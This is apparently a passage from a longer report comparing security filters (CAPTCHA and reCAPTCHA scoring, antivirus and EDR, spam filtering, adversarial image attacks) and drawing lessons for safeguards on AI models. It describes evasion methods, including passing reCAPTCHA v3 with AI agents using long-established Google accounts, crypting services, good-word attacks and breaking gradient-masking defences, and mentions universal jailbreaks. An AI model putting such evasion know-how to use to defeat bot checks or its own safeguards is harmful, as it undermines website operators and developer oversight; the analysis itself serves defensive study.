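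The website receives a score from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a legitimate visit). Google's technical guide, *reCAPTCHA v3*, suggests starting with a threshold of 0.5. There are 11 possible scores, but according to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, a website that hasn't set up billing sees only 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, so for that website any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 has the same effect.

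Google advises websites not to block visitors with low scores outright. A website can instead ask for a second proof of identity at login, for example, or hold a comment for a moderator. A mistake then delays an honest visitor instead of shutting them out, so the website can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

Turnstile comes from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. According to the United Nations University (UNU), it makes the visitor's browser do small calculations in the background. One visitor won't notice them, but they add up for someone who makes millions of visits. Turnstile also tests whether the browser behaves like an ordinary one. Cloudflare tells the website whether the visitor passed or failed, so the website has no score to interpret.

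In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product called Fraud Defense. When a visit looks fraudulent, the website can ask for a person to scan a QR code. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, says the aim is to make automated fraud "economically unviable". A related method is device attestation, in which a phone's hardware or system software cryptographically signs a statement that the device is genuine and unaltered. Both methods tie an attempt to a physical device, which costs more than a puzzle answer. But a solving service could in principle forward the QR code to a worker who has a phone. The cost would depend on how many scans Google accepts from one phone, and Zhen doesn't give a limit.

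Fraud Defense also has to deal with AI agents that shop or fill in forms for real customers. Blocking all automated traffic would turn these customers away. Google therefore supports Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for agents to sign their requests. A website can then check who operates an agent and decide whether to admit it. But signatures identify only the agents whose operators want to be identified. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems can measure only traffic that is declared as automated or matches a known pattern, so agents that imitate people can go uncounted.

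### How well scoring works

There is little public evidence that scoring has reduced abuse. Google's main figure is an average 51% fall in account takeovers, but Zhen doesn't say how Google measured it or what the customers used before. The figure also covers the whole product, including checks at login and payment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The WordPress and Humble Bundle figures show that fewer people saw puzzles, which is a different benefit.

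Figures from across the web aren't encouraging, though they can't settle the question. Ousat and colleagues cite a count of 193 billion attempts in 2024 to log in with stolen passwords, 66% more than the year before. They also cite an analysis of 22 groups that carry out such attacks, in which 65% of the attacks used solving services and borrowed home internet addresses, and 85% of the targeted organisations had some form of bot detection. Attempts might have grown even faster without scoring, and many of them fail.

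The best evidence comes from Ousat and colleagues' own tests of how hard the systems are to get past. They built login pages protected by four common products, kept the pages online for more than eight months, and ran the seven solving services against them 100 times each.

| Defence | Services that offer to solve it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA version 2 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% |
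| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA version 3, threshold 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, average 23% |

Version 3 did much better than the other systems, probably because the service's answer comes from a browser with little history that Google trusts. But an attacker can choose the best service, so its result matters more than the average. BestCaptchaSolver passed 63% of the time and charges at most $3.00 per thousand, or less than half a cent per success. If the website asks for a phone number after a low score, the attacker can drop that attempt and start again for at most another 0.3 cents. To raise the attacker's cost, the website has to link the attempts and act on the failures, as in the penalty calculation in the first section.

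Turnstile has no picture puzzle for workers to solve, yet every service that offered to pass it succeeded every time. Removing puzzles doesn't make a system safer if attackers can buy whatever it checks for instead.

### Buying a good score

Some attackers have targeted the score itself. Ousat and colleagues describe one earlier attack that trained a program to move the mouse as a person would and got a passing score up to 97.4% of the time. Another used the reCAPTCHA version 3 score as its training signal and, after months of training, escaped detection up to 99.6% of the time. An adaptive attacker can learn more from a score than from a pass or fail, because the score shows whether a small change helped. Anyone can get these scores by setting up a website with reCAPTCHA and visiting it.

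Ousat and colleagues found a simpler way to get past version 3 by changing only the browser the AI agent used. Version 3 rejected two agents in all 20 tries when they used their usual automated browser, ordinary Chrome in a private window, or Chrome signed in to a new Google account. It accepted the same agents in at least 18 of 20 tries when they used a Chrome profile with a long-established Google account, and the remaining failures were the agents' own mistakes. So in this test version 3 relied mainly on the account's history, and the agents didn't need to move the mouse like a person.

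An attacker who needs established accounts has to buy, steal or slowly build them, which could cost far more than solving a puzzle. Ousat and colleagues found that once they had such an account, it worked for different agents and added no measurable cost per attempt. They didn't show that one account could support a large campaign, and Google might well notice thousands of logins from it. But honest people must be able to produce the signals that earn a good score, so attackers can obtain those signals too.

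### Who pays for the score

Puzzles inconvenience everyone a little. UNU cites a finding that people fail distorted text on the first try 8.66% of the time, and nearly 30% of the time if the text is case-sensitive. Risk scoring spares most people this trouble but gives more of it to those who look unusual, such as people who block cookies or use privacy software. Complaints started within weeks of Google's 2013 announcement. Commenters said the puzzles were much harder, or failed automatically, in a private browser window with no Google cookies. One said they had removed reCAPTCHA from their own website because of its mistakes. These complaints are anecdotes, and Ousat and colleagues tested agents, not people, in private windows. Nobody has published a reliable false positive rate for people who use privacy tools.

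False positives are also harder to notice without a puzzle, because a visitor with a low score may see only that a form didn't submit. *reCAPTCHA v3 Score Always 0.1?*, published by the competitor rCAPTCHA, describes legitimate visitors stuck at 0.1 with no explanation and no way to appeal. The website's owner may not know the reason either, because Google provides reason codes, such as one for unusually heavy traffic from a single source, only to sites with billing set up.

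Device checks can exclude people completely. In 2026 Google began requiring Android phones to run a recent version of Google Play Services to pass reCAPTCHA. McNeal (2026), in *Google wants you to prove you're human*, notes that this is a serious problem for people who use GrapheneOS and other versions of Android without Google's software. Many of them chose those systems for privacy or security, so the check is most likely to fail people who avoid Google's software, even if they have done nothing suspicious.

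Scoring also works better with more data on visitors' behaviour, whereas a puzzle on the sign-up page only required checking the answer. Google recommends running version 3 on many pages of a website, including in the background on pages with no form to protect. This helps it recognise attackers who move from page to page, but it also puts Google's code on pages where people are just browsing.

Few websites could build such a system themselves, because it needs traffic data from many others. Ousat and colleagues looked for four leading products on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786 of them. Version 3 of Google's reCAPTCHA accounted for 67% of these and version 2 for another 25%, so 92% relied on Google. The search missed products that appear only on sign-up or login pages, and it didn't cover other suppliers. A change in Google's scoring can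 therefore affect visitors to many unrelated websites, and an attacker who learns to get a good score can use the method on all of them. In *Google Cloud Fraud Defense*, Friendly Captcha, another competitor, contrasts its product with Google's by promising no device certification and no dependence on Google.

### Puzzles as a fallback

Companies that rely on scores still use puzzles, both behind reCAPTCHA's checkbox and elsewhere. In mid-2026 Google was testing a challenge in which visitors wave or make other gestures at a webcam. Anyone who can't do this gets a picture or audio puzzle instead.

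Some puzzles still slow down strong AI models. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) relays an account of a restricted Claude model that had to pick the shape that didn't match the others, and went over the same images so many times that the puzzle expired. Only two of the seven solving services in Ousat and colleagues' study supported hCaptcha's hard puzzles. Using hard puzzles as a fallback can still add cost and delay, particularly if the website limits the number of tries.

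### What set off the switch

In its announcements in 2013, 2014 and 2018, Google gave two main reasons for the change: machines could read distorted text, and puzzles annoyed people. Google didn't mention paid solvers in these announcements, although by 2010 they had made it largely irrelevant whether a machine could read the text. Google had announced its risk analysis six months before its 99.8% result, so that result wasn't the original public reason for the change.

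The warning went unheeded for three to ten years before Google announced its risk analysis in 2013, depending on which warning counts. Mori and Malik beat Yahoo!'s puzzle in 2003, but Yahoo! could replace that puzzle. The first warning that applied to distorted text in general came in 2005, when Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues found that a neural network read single distorted letters at least as well as people did. The earliest advertisement for a paid solver that Motoyama and colleagues found dates from September 2006, and their own study appeared in 2010.

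The delay was partly reasonable. As late as 2010, a website could still replace a broken puzzle before a software solver paid for itself, so repairs were worth making against programs, though they did nothing to stop paid workers. Google also kept distorted text after it had stopped relying on it. It shut down the original reCAPTCHA in April 2018, according to the personal blog ice-ice-bear (2026), four and a half years after it had started judging visitors by their behaviour.

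## Antivirus signatures and the move to watching behaviour

Antivirus software lacks the advantage that Motoyama and colleagues saw in CAPTCHAs, because the attackers produce the new material. They write malicious programs, or malware, which the software has to pick out from the harmless files on a computer.

The first antivirus products looked for exact matches to known viruses. A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, and early viruses made identical copies. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, describes the method from inside Symantec, one of the largest antivirus companies. An analyst studied each new virus and chose a sequence of bytes, called a signature, that appeared in every copy and, ideally, in no other program. The scanner searched a customer's files for every signature on its list and reported any match.

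The virus researcher Bontchev points out that an analyst can often add a signature quickly, without working out everything the virus does, and that the scanner can check a program before it runs. On most personal computers of the time, a running program could change anything in memory, including the operating system, so it was much safer to catch a virus beforehand.

### Viruses that change their appearance

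Virus writers responded by encrypting the virus with a different key for each victim. Only a short decryption routine, which unscrambled the rest when the program ran, stayed the same. Analysts could still take a signature from this routine, but it might contain only 10 to 15 distinct bytes. Such short signatures were more likely to match harmless programs, so false positives increased.

Polymorphic viruses removed this last fixed part. Each one carried a "mutation engine" that generated a new decryption routine for each new infection. The routines all did the same job with different instructions, so a scanner had no constant sequence to search for. According to Nachenberg, some engines could produce billions of billions of billions of these routines.

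Antivirus companies then began running each suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it could do no harm, and waiting for it to decrypt itself. The decrypted virus was the same every time, so an ordinary signature could identify it. The difficulty was deciding how long to wait. Waiting five minutes per program would have caught almost every polymorphic virus, but no customer would have put up with it. A virus could outlast a shorter wait by starting with instructions that did nothing.

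Even so, in 1997 Nachenberg considered the problem of polymorphic viruses under control. Virus writers often spent weeks or months on a mutation engine that an analyst with the new technique could deal with in minutes or hours.

By 2014 attackers had automated the work of evading antivirus software. Krebs (2014) describes "crypting" services, which scan a customer's malware with all the antivirus products on the market, disguise it again and repeat until none of them detects it. Some of these services also checked the malware at regular intervals and replaced it automatically. Antivirus software was unlikely to warn someone who opened a malicious attachment within 12 to 24 hours of its release.

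A crypting service has its own copies of the scanners, so it can test malware against them as often as it likes without contacting the antivirus company, whereas an attacker who fails a CAPTCHA has at least contacted the website. In the notation of the first section, *b* is zero for the crypting service, and the antivirus company may first see the malware after it has reached its victims.

### Half a million files a day

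The number of malicious files grew too fast for people to examine them all. Eugene Kaspersky (2011) recalls that in the early days of his antivirus company, he and his colleagues "pecked away" at viruses one by one. By 2011 the company was receiving 70,000 malicious files a day. The figure rose to 200,000 in 2012 and 315,000 in 2013, and Kaspersky (2014) reported 325,000. Growth then slowed. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) gives an average of 500,000 a day, 7% more than a year earlier.

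These figures count files, and a crypting service can turn one piece of malware into any number of files, so they are a poor measure of how many new programs attackers wrote.

Antivirus companies could handle the volume of new malware by automating the analysis behind their signatures, and Kaspersky (2016) says that they had to. Automation doesn't help with malware that nobody has seen before, because a signature only protects people after the first victim, and custom malware may only ever have one victim. When hackers broke into the New York Times, they installed 45 pieces of custom malware over three months. The newspaper's Symantec antivirus products identified one of them, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *New York Times Hacked by China* (2013).

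### Cohen's proof

Long before crypting services existed, the computer scientist Fred Cohen had proved that no virus detector can be perfect. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, starts by supposing that someone has written one. Call it *D*. Given any program, *D* always gives the right answer about whether that program is a virus. An attacker could then write a program that runs *D* on its own code and does the opposite of what the answer implies:

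- If *D* returns "virus", the program infects nothing. It isn't a virus, so *D* was wrong.
- If *D* returns "not a virus", the program infects other files. It is a virus, so *D* was wrong again.

Since *D* gets this program wrong either way, a detector that is right about every program can't exist.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans derives the same result from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Evans takes any program *P*, redirects everything it writes to temporary copies so that it can't infect real files, and adds an instruction at the end to infect a file. The combined program is a virus if *P* stops and harmless if *P* runs forever. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument works for almost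 any behaviour, not just infection, and researchers have since proved related results about filters for AI models.

The proof shows that every detector makes at least one mistake, but not that mistakes must be common or involve programs anyone would write. A detector can avoid missing viruses by flagging every program, or avoid false positives by flagging none. Antivirus companies choose something in between, and the proof doesn't limit how good that compromise can be.

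Cohen didn't think detection was useless either. He noted that defenders can build a detector for any particular virus, and that attackers can write a virus that gets past any particular detector. For example, if a scanner looks for a virus whose first line is 1234567, the attacker can change the line to 123456. Who wins depends on how much effort each change takes the two sides, which the proof doesn't address.

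Cohen also considered watching what programs do, and argued that this couldn't be exact either. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, can produce a new version of itself, so it counts as a virus by Cohen's definition even though it is legitimate. Evans is more hopeful about tools that intervene while a program is running. Cohen's contradictory program evades a detector by waiting for its result and then infecting a file, but a monitor that blocks the infection when it is attempted doesn't have to predict anything. Evans accepts that someone still has to define harmful behaviour without also blocking useful programs, which is close to Cohen's objection. Backup software and ransomware, for example, both read and copy thousands of files.

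Cohen suggested accepting some errors and raising an alarm when normally rare actions became too frequent, such as one user's changes spreading quickly into other people's files. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but only by making the virus spread more slowly, which would limit the damage even if the alarm never went off.

### "Antivirus is dead"

In May 2014 Brian Dye, Symantec's senior vice president for information security, told the Wall Street Journal that antivirus "is dead" and that the company didn't think of it as a moneymaker. He estimated that it caught just 45% of cyberattacks, according to ChannelWeb's *Symantec admits anti-virus is dead*.

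The 45% is a rough figure. PBS also reported a study by RedSocks, a Dutch malware detection company, in which antivirus software missed more than 25% of malicious files in early 2014. The software may have caught nearly three-quarters of the files, but the 45% is a share of attacks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both companies also had a reason to stress the failures, since RedSocks sold another kind of detection and Symantec was about to do the same.

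Dye soon qualified the remark, saying, "The era of antivirus-only is over" (Hackett, 2014, *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)*). Symantec kept selling antivirus, which still brought in more than 40% of its revenue. In the terms of the first section, the company had stopped relying on the filter without removing it. Most security specialists had reached the same view seven or eight years earlier, according to Hackett, so Dye's statement was news mainly because of who made it. Symantec then added services that briefed business customers on threats and looked for intruders already in their networks.

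### Recording what programs do

Chuvakin (2013), then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, proposed the name "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" for new tools that detect and investigate suspicious activity on individual endpoints, which are devices on a network such as laptops, phones and servers. By 2015 the industry had shortened the name to endpoint detection and response, or EDR. A White House memo (2021) on introducing EDR across the US government describes it as continuous monitoring and data collection combined with automated, rule-based analysis and response.

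Suppose an employee opens an invoice that contains newly disguised malware. The signature scan finds nothing. The EDR software then records that the document has started a command-line program, and that the program has downloaded a second file that is reading the employee's saved passwords. Each step could have an innocent explanation, but the sequence is unusual enough to raise an alert. An analyst can disconnect the laptop and search the records of every other machine for the same sequence.

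Using a crypting service to change how a file looks costs almost nothing, but the attacker still has to do the same things after getting in. EDR also makes failure a bigger setback, because an attacker caught at this stage loses access that may have taken weeks to gain.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has tested how well this works by having its own staff attack organisations that run critical infrastructure. In one test, described in eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, three employees clicked on malicious links and the malware ran on their machines. A tool that only prevented infection would have failed, but each click set off a medium-severity alert, and security staff cut off the attackers' access by isolating the machines after about 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

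### Signatures as the first layer

Signatures remained useful because most attackers don't make custom malware. Krebs pointed out that some criminals don't use a crypting service, or use a bad one. In *Is Antivirus Dead?*, Schneier (2014) agreed that antivirus still stops the unsophisticated attacks he called the internet's "background radiation". Analysts also don't have to investigate the files that a quick scan blocks.

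Recent tests still find that products stop most malware early. AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026) covers 12 security products and 334 malware samples found in circulation. On average, the products blocked 100% of the samples. They stopped 84% at the web layer, as the malware arrived, and only 2% once it was running. Modern products block known malicious websites and use other methods too, so signatures don't account for all of these blocks. Nobody had adapted the samples to beat these 12 products, so the result is compatible with the New York Times break-in, where the attackers had prepared malware for one target.

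### Analysts' time and quieter attackers

An antivirus scanner can delete a file by itself, but many EDR alerts need a person to interpret them. If a company has 10,000 machines and each produces one false alert a month, its analysts receive about 330 false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 55 hours a day, which is full-time work for seven analysts.

In another of the CISA tests that eWeek describes, the EDR tools raised alerts as the attackers took over four workstations, but the defenders didn't respond effectively. CISA blamed this partly on the number of distracting alerts and partly on poor communication between the security team and the people who ran the systems. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an organisation that relied too heavily on EDR, had too little protection on the network and was slow to act on the signs it did find. Two cases can't show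 how often EDR fails, but the software had detected something in both.

Attackers have also adapted to the new tools by behaving more like ordinary users. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) reports that attacks increasingly use legitimate parts of Windows, and that security products may notice them only after they have started. According to CrowdStrike, a large EDR company, 82% of the attacks it detected in 2025 used no malware (quoted in Swif, 2026). The attackers often log in with stolen passwords instead. A signature scanner then has nothing to match, and an EDR tool has to distinguish the intruder from the employee whose password was stolen.

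This hasn't made malware obsolete, because attackers use it to steal the passwords. Kaspersky's detections of password-stealing programs rose by 59% in 2025.

### The CrowdStrike outage

EDR software needs deep access to a computer to see what every program is doing. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole machine rather than a single program.

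On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent Falcon customers an update that crashed their computers and left many restarting repeatedly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows devices had failed. This was less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to Microsoft figures in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but hospitals cancelled appointments and Delta cancelled thousands of flights. Delta's chief executive put the airline's losses at $500 million, though the two companies disputed who was to blame. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says it took until 29 July for about 99% of its Windows software to be back online.

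The update was part of the contest with attackers. According to The Hacker News (2024), CrowdStrike had added a way to detect new techniques that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The new detection rules expected 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March.

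Traditional antivirus software also has privileged access and frequent updates, so the move to EDR didn't create this risk. But a company that relies on EDR can't easily reduce the access or the updates, because the tool needs the access to observe programs and the updates to keep up with attackers. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage from a faulty rule by sending the update to a small share of customers first, but doing so with a sound rule would have delayed protection for most customers.

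## Email spam, where the filter was kept

Spammers have been adapting to email filters for more than twenty years, and they disguise their messages much as virus writers disguised their code. Email providers have added other defences but still depend on filters that scan message content.

### Scoring a message

A spam filter learns from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. One of the simplest kinds, the naive Bayes filter, compares how often each word appears in the two piles. It starts with the overall odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by a ratio for each word:

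odds of spam = overall odds × (share of spam with word 1 ÷ share of legitimate mail with word 1) × (the same for word 2) × …

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A message contains "pharmacy", which is 40 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "discount", which is five times as common. The odds rise to 200 to 1, a 99.5% chance of spam. (The filter is "naive" because it treats the words as independent, though they often appear together.)

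A spammer can lower this score just by adding words. If the message also includes three words that are each ten times as common in ordinary office mail as in spam, the odds of spam fall by a factor of 1,000, and the probability drops to 17%. Lowd and Meek described such "good word attacks" in 2005, and studies that test language models as spam filters, such as *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), still cite their paper.

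The trick stops working once the filter has been trained on enough of these messages. As people report them as spam, the three office words become more common in the spam pile. Once the words are equally common in both piles, their ratios are 1 and the odds return to 200 to 1. The spammer then has to find new words, while the provider only has to retrain the filter. People can also correct the filter by moving legitimate mail out of the spam folder.

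Modern filters learn from combinations of features instead of one word at a time. *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (Van Allen, 2015) reports that Gmail was using a neural network by July 2015. In 2024 Google added a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) credits the model with blocking 20% more spam and reviewing 1,000 times more user reports each day. Speed matters because attackers change their material often. Google says 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from day to day.

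### How much spam gets through

Google says Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, says it blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, and Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* gives a similar figure of nearly 10 million a minute. If the rate is exactly 99.9%, about 15 million unwanted messages a day still get through, an average of one every five or six months for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users.

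These are Google's own figures, and Kumaran doesn't explain how the company counts the spam it misses, but an older outside test supports the claim that large providers filter well. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. They added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists and counted the spam that reached the inbox. In a campaign advertising an online pharmacy, about one message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about one in 760. The test covered one botnet for a few weeks, so it can't rank the providers.

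The Storm botnet was already sending a different message to every recipient. Its control servers gave each hijacked computer a template, a list of addresses and lists of interchangeable words, which the computer combined to write each email. Kanich and colleagues argue that filters had forced spammers to vary their text and to send far more messages to reach the same number of people.

### Judging the sender

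Providers also judge a message by where it comes from. A blocklist records the internet addresses of computers that have sent spam, so a mail server can reject a message before reading it. Kanich and colleagues checked 40,864 of Storm's machines and found 81% of them on one such list. Most were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. Half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. In the pharmacy campaign, mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages, partly because of blocklists and partly because many addresses didn't exist.

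Blocklists had helped create botnets, because spammers needed a steady supply of computers with no bad history. Providers can also track the reputation of a domain, such as a shop's web address, but only if they can tell that a message really comes from that domain, and email's original design let anyone put any address in the sender field.

Three standards help receivers detect forged sender addresses. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver checks against a key the domain has published. With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the receiver checks that the domain in the sender address shown to the reader matches one verified by SPF or DKIM, and the domain's owner can ask receivers to quarantine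 or reject messages that fail.

Few domains adopted DMARC voluntarily. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) put adoption at 4.6% and argued that such standards bring little benefit until many domains use them, so adoption needed outside pressure. The US government applied that pressure to its own agencies in 2017, and their adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

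Google and Yahoo applied the same pressure to companies. Since February 2024, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts has had to use all three standards and, for marketing mail, let people unsubscribe with one click. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* also tells these senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 reports per 5,000 messages. A sender above that limit can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. In November 2025, Google began enforcing the rules more strictly, permanently rejecting some messages that don't comply.

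By October 2024 Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a fall of 265 billion over the year, according to Google figures in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services. The figures show that senders complied, but they don't measure how much spam disappeared, because a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate it.

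When a spammer sends from a domain that no one else uses, every complaint counts against that domain. The spammer can escape the bad reputation by registering another domain, a problem Friedman and Resnick described in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms." Google therefore makes newcomers wait for trust. It advises senders to increase their volume gradually, and it enforces its rules on new domains sooner than on established ones.

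### Twelve million messages for one sale

Spammers can put up with all this only while their sales cover the cost of sending. Kanich and colleagues set out to measure how many messages it takes to make one sale, which nobody outside the business knew. Sending spam themselves would have been illegal and unethical, so they changed spam that the Storm botnet was already sending.

Storm's hijacked computers received their instructions through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of these. As instructions passed through, the researchers' software replaced links to the spammers' pharmacy with links to a harmless copy. The copy had the same products and shopping cart, but anyone who clicked "Checkout" got an error message before entering a name or card number. The researchers counted each such click as a sale, so their figure may include people who would have changed their minds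 or whose cards wouldn't have worked.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site, without automated visitors | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

The spam produced one sale per 12.4 million messages. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's machines, so they estimated that the whole campaign earned about $7,000 a day. A security expert at IBM had claimed that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day".

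At the reported market price of $80 per million messages, each sale would have cost about $990 in sending fees and brought in less than $100, roughly half of which would probably have gone to the pharmacy's operators. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were sending the spam on their own behalf and paying little more than the wages of a few programmers. They warned against applying their numbers to other campaigns. But if margins were this thin, even an imperfect filter could threaten profits, because halving the number of messages that reached an inbox would halve the income and leave wages unchanged.

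### Three banks

Kanich and many of the same colleagues studied what happens after someone clicks a link in spam in a larger project, *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011). They collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam and had software visit the sites. They concentrated on sites selling medicines, copies of luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these sites belonged to "affiliate programmes", which ran the shops, took the payments and paid spammers a commission.

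The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card each time, and the company that issued the cards told them which bank had taken each payment. Card networks authorised 76 of the orders, which went through only 13 banks. When the researchers weighted the programmes by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payment for more than 95% of the goods.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and rent a new server almost at once. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that Western banks refuse card payments to the banks that served spammers. Defenders could update a list of those banks with a few test purchases, faster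 than sellers could find another bank.

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and brand owners began making undercover purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes through two years of test purchases, recording what happened at the next purchase whenever a seller stopped using an account.

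| Seller and account | Number of accounts | Next purchase used the same bank | Next purchase used another bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints made pharmacies change banks but didn't usually stop them from selling. Changing banks was still expensive, because a bank typically held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for months and could keep it if the account closed. Some sellers stood to lose more than $1 million.

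Software sellers did worse. The 38% is only six accounts, but messages from inside the trade also suggest this. One large software maker had complained about every programme, and then about each new account they opened. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," a forum member wrote, using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, the same member reported that all the programmes had closed. In fact, two had survived by dropping that company's products, since only the brand's owner could complain.

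The pharmacies that stayed in business had to build their own filters to keep out undercover buyers. Some telephoned new customers or asked for a scan of a driving licence. These checks had false positives too. One advertiser said only about 10% of orders went through after a programme began asking for photo identification. Other sellers risked heavy fines by disguising their payments as payments for groceries or cosmetics.

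Google (2015) cited the disruption of payments as a success and wanted to use similar methods to escape a "reactive defense cycle". But cutting off payments didn't end spam, and Gmail still blocks 15 billion messages each day. The method works only on spammers who sell something by card, not on fraudsters after passwords, who don't need a merchant account.

### Why the filter lasted, and what carries over to AI models

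Most spam that gets through does little harm. Gmail can miss 15 million messages a day and still satisfy its users, because almost everyone deletes them. The provider can also act after a miss. In the Storm study, only about a tenth of the pharmacy's visitors clicked immediately. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* describes warnings that Gmail shows when someone clicks a suspicious link in a delivered message. But if an AI model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, that single answer may do serious harm, and the developer can't take it back.

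Some email is closer to the weapons case, because a single phishing message can let an intruder into a company, as CISA's tests showed. Google treats possible phishing more cautiously than ordinary spam. According to ITPro, Gmail delays less than 0.05% of messages on average to examine them more thoroughly.

Spammers also need to send an enormous number of messages. If a sale takes 12.4 million messages, a filter that stops most of them can ruin the business even though some get through. A person who wants help with a weapon may need only a few good answers. A long project would take more questions, which gives the developer more chances to block one, but a universal jailbreak could get them all through.

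The defender's ability to see the traffic is the condition that carries over best from spam filtering to AI models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can read every request and answer, much as Gmail can compare messages across billions of mailboxes. If the company releases the model's weights, it can't see the requests and answers when other people run the model on their own computers.

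But a company can see a message without knowing that its filter got it wrong. Gmail learns about missed spam from annoyed recipients, who report it for free. Someone who gets a model to help with a weapon has no reason to tell the developer. The developer has to look for these failures itself, by paying testers to attack the model or searching past conversations, and it may never learn about the ones it misses.

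## Adversarial images and trained refusals

A model that survives testers' attacks may only have faced weak attacks, since testers report only the weaknesses they find. Researchers learned this over more than a decade of attacking image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. In 2013 they found that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. They call a picture changed this way an adversarial example.

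Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce its error on a picture. To make an adversarial image, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture's pixels to increase the error. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel. The attacker changes them all slightly, undoes any change beyond a fixed limit, and repeats this, often hundreds of times. A common limit is 8 steps for each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

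Researchers usually assume a "white-box" attacker, who has a copy of the classifier and knows how its defence works. Like a crypting service with its own antivirus scanners, this attacker can fail any number of times without the defender noticing.

### Defences that failed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Each paper argued that its defence worked against white-box attackers. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, for example by adding a step that had no gradient or by altering the picture at random before classifying it. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual gradient-based search couldn't find them. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients, or averaged them over many random draws, and broke six of the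 seven defences completely and the other partially.

Other researchers responded by attacking their own defences more carefully. The share of new defences tested against an adaptive attacker rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then chose 13 defences from leading conferences and broke all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The new attacks reduced the accuracy of most of these defences to that of a baseline classifier, which means they gave no protection.

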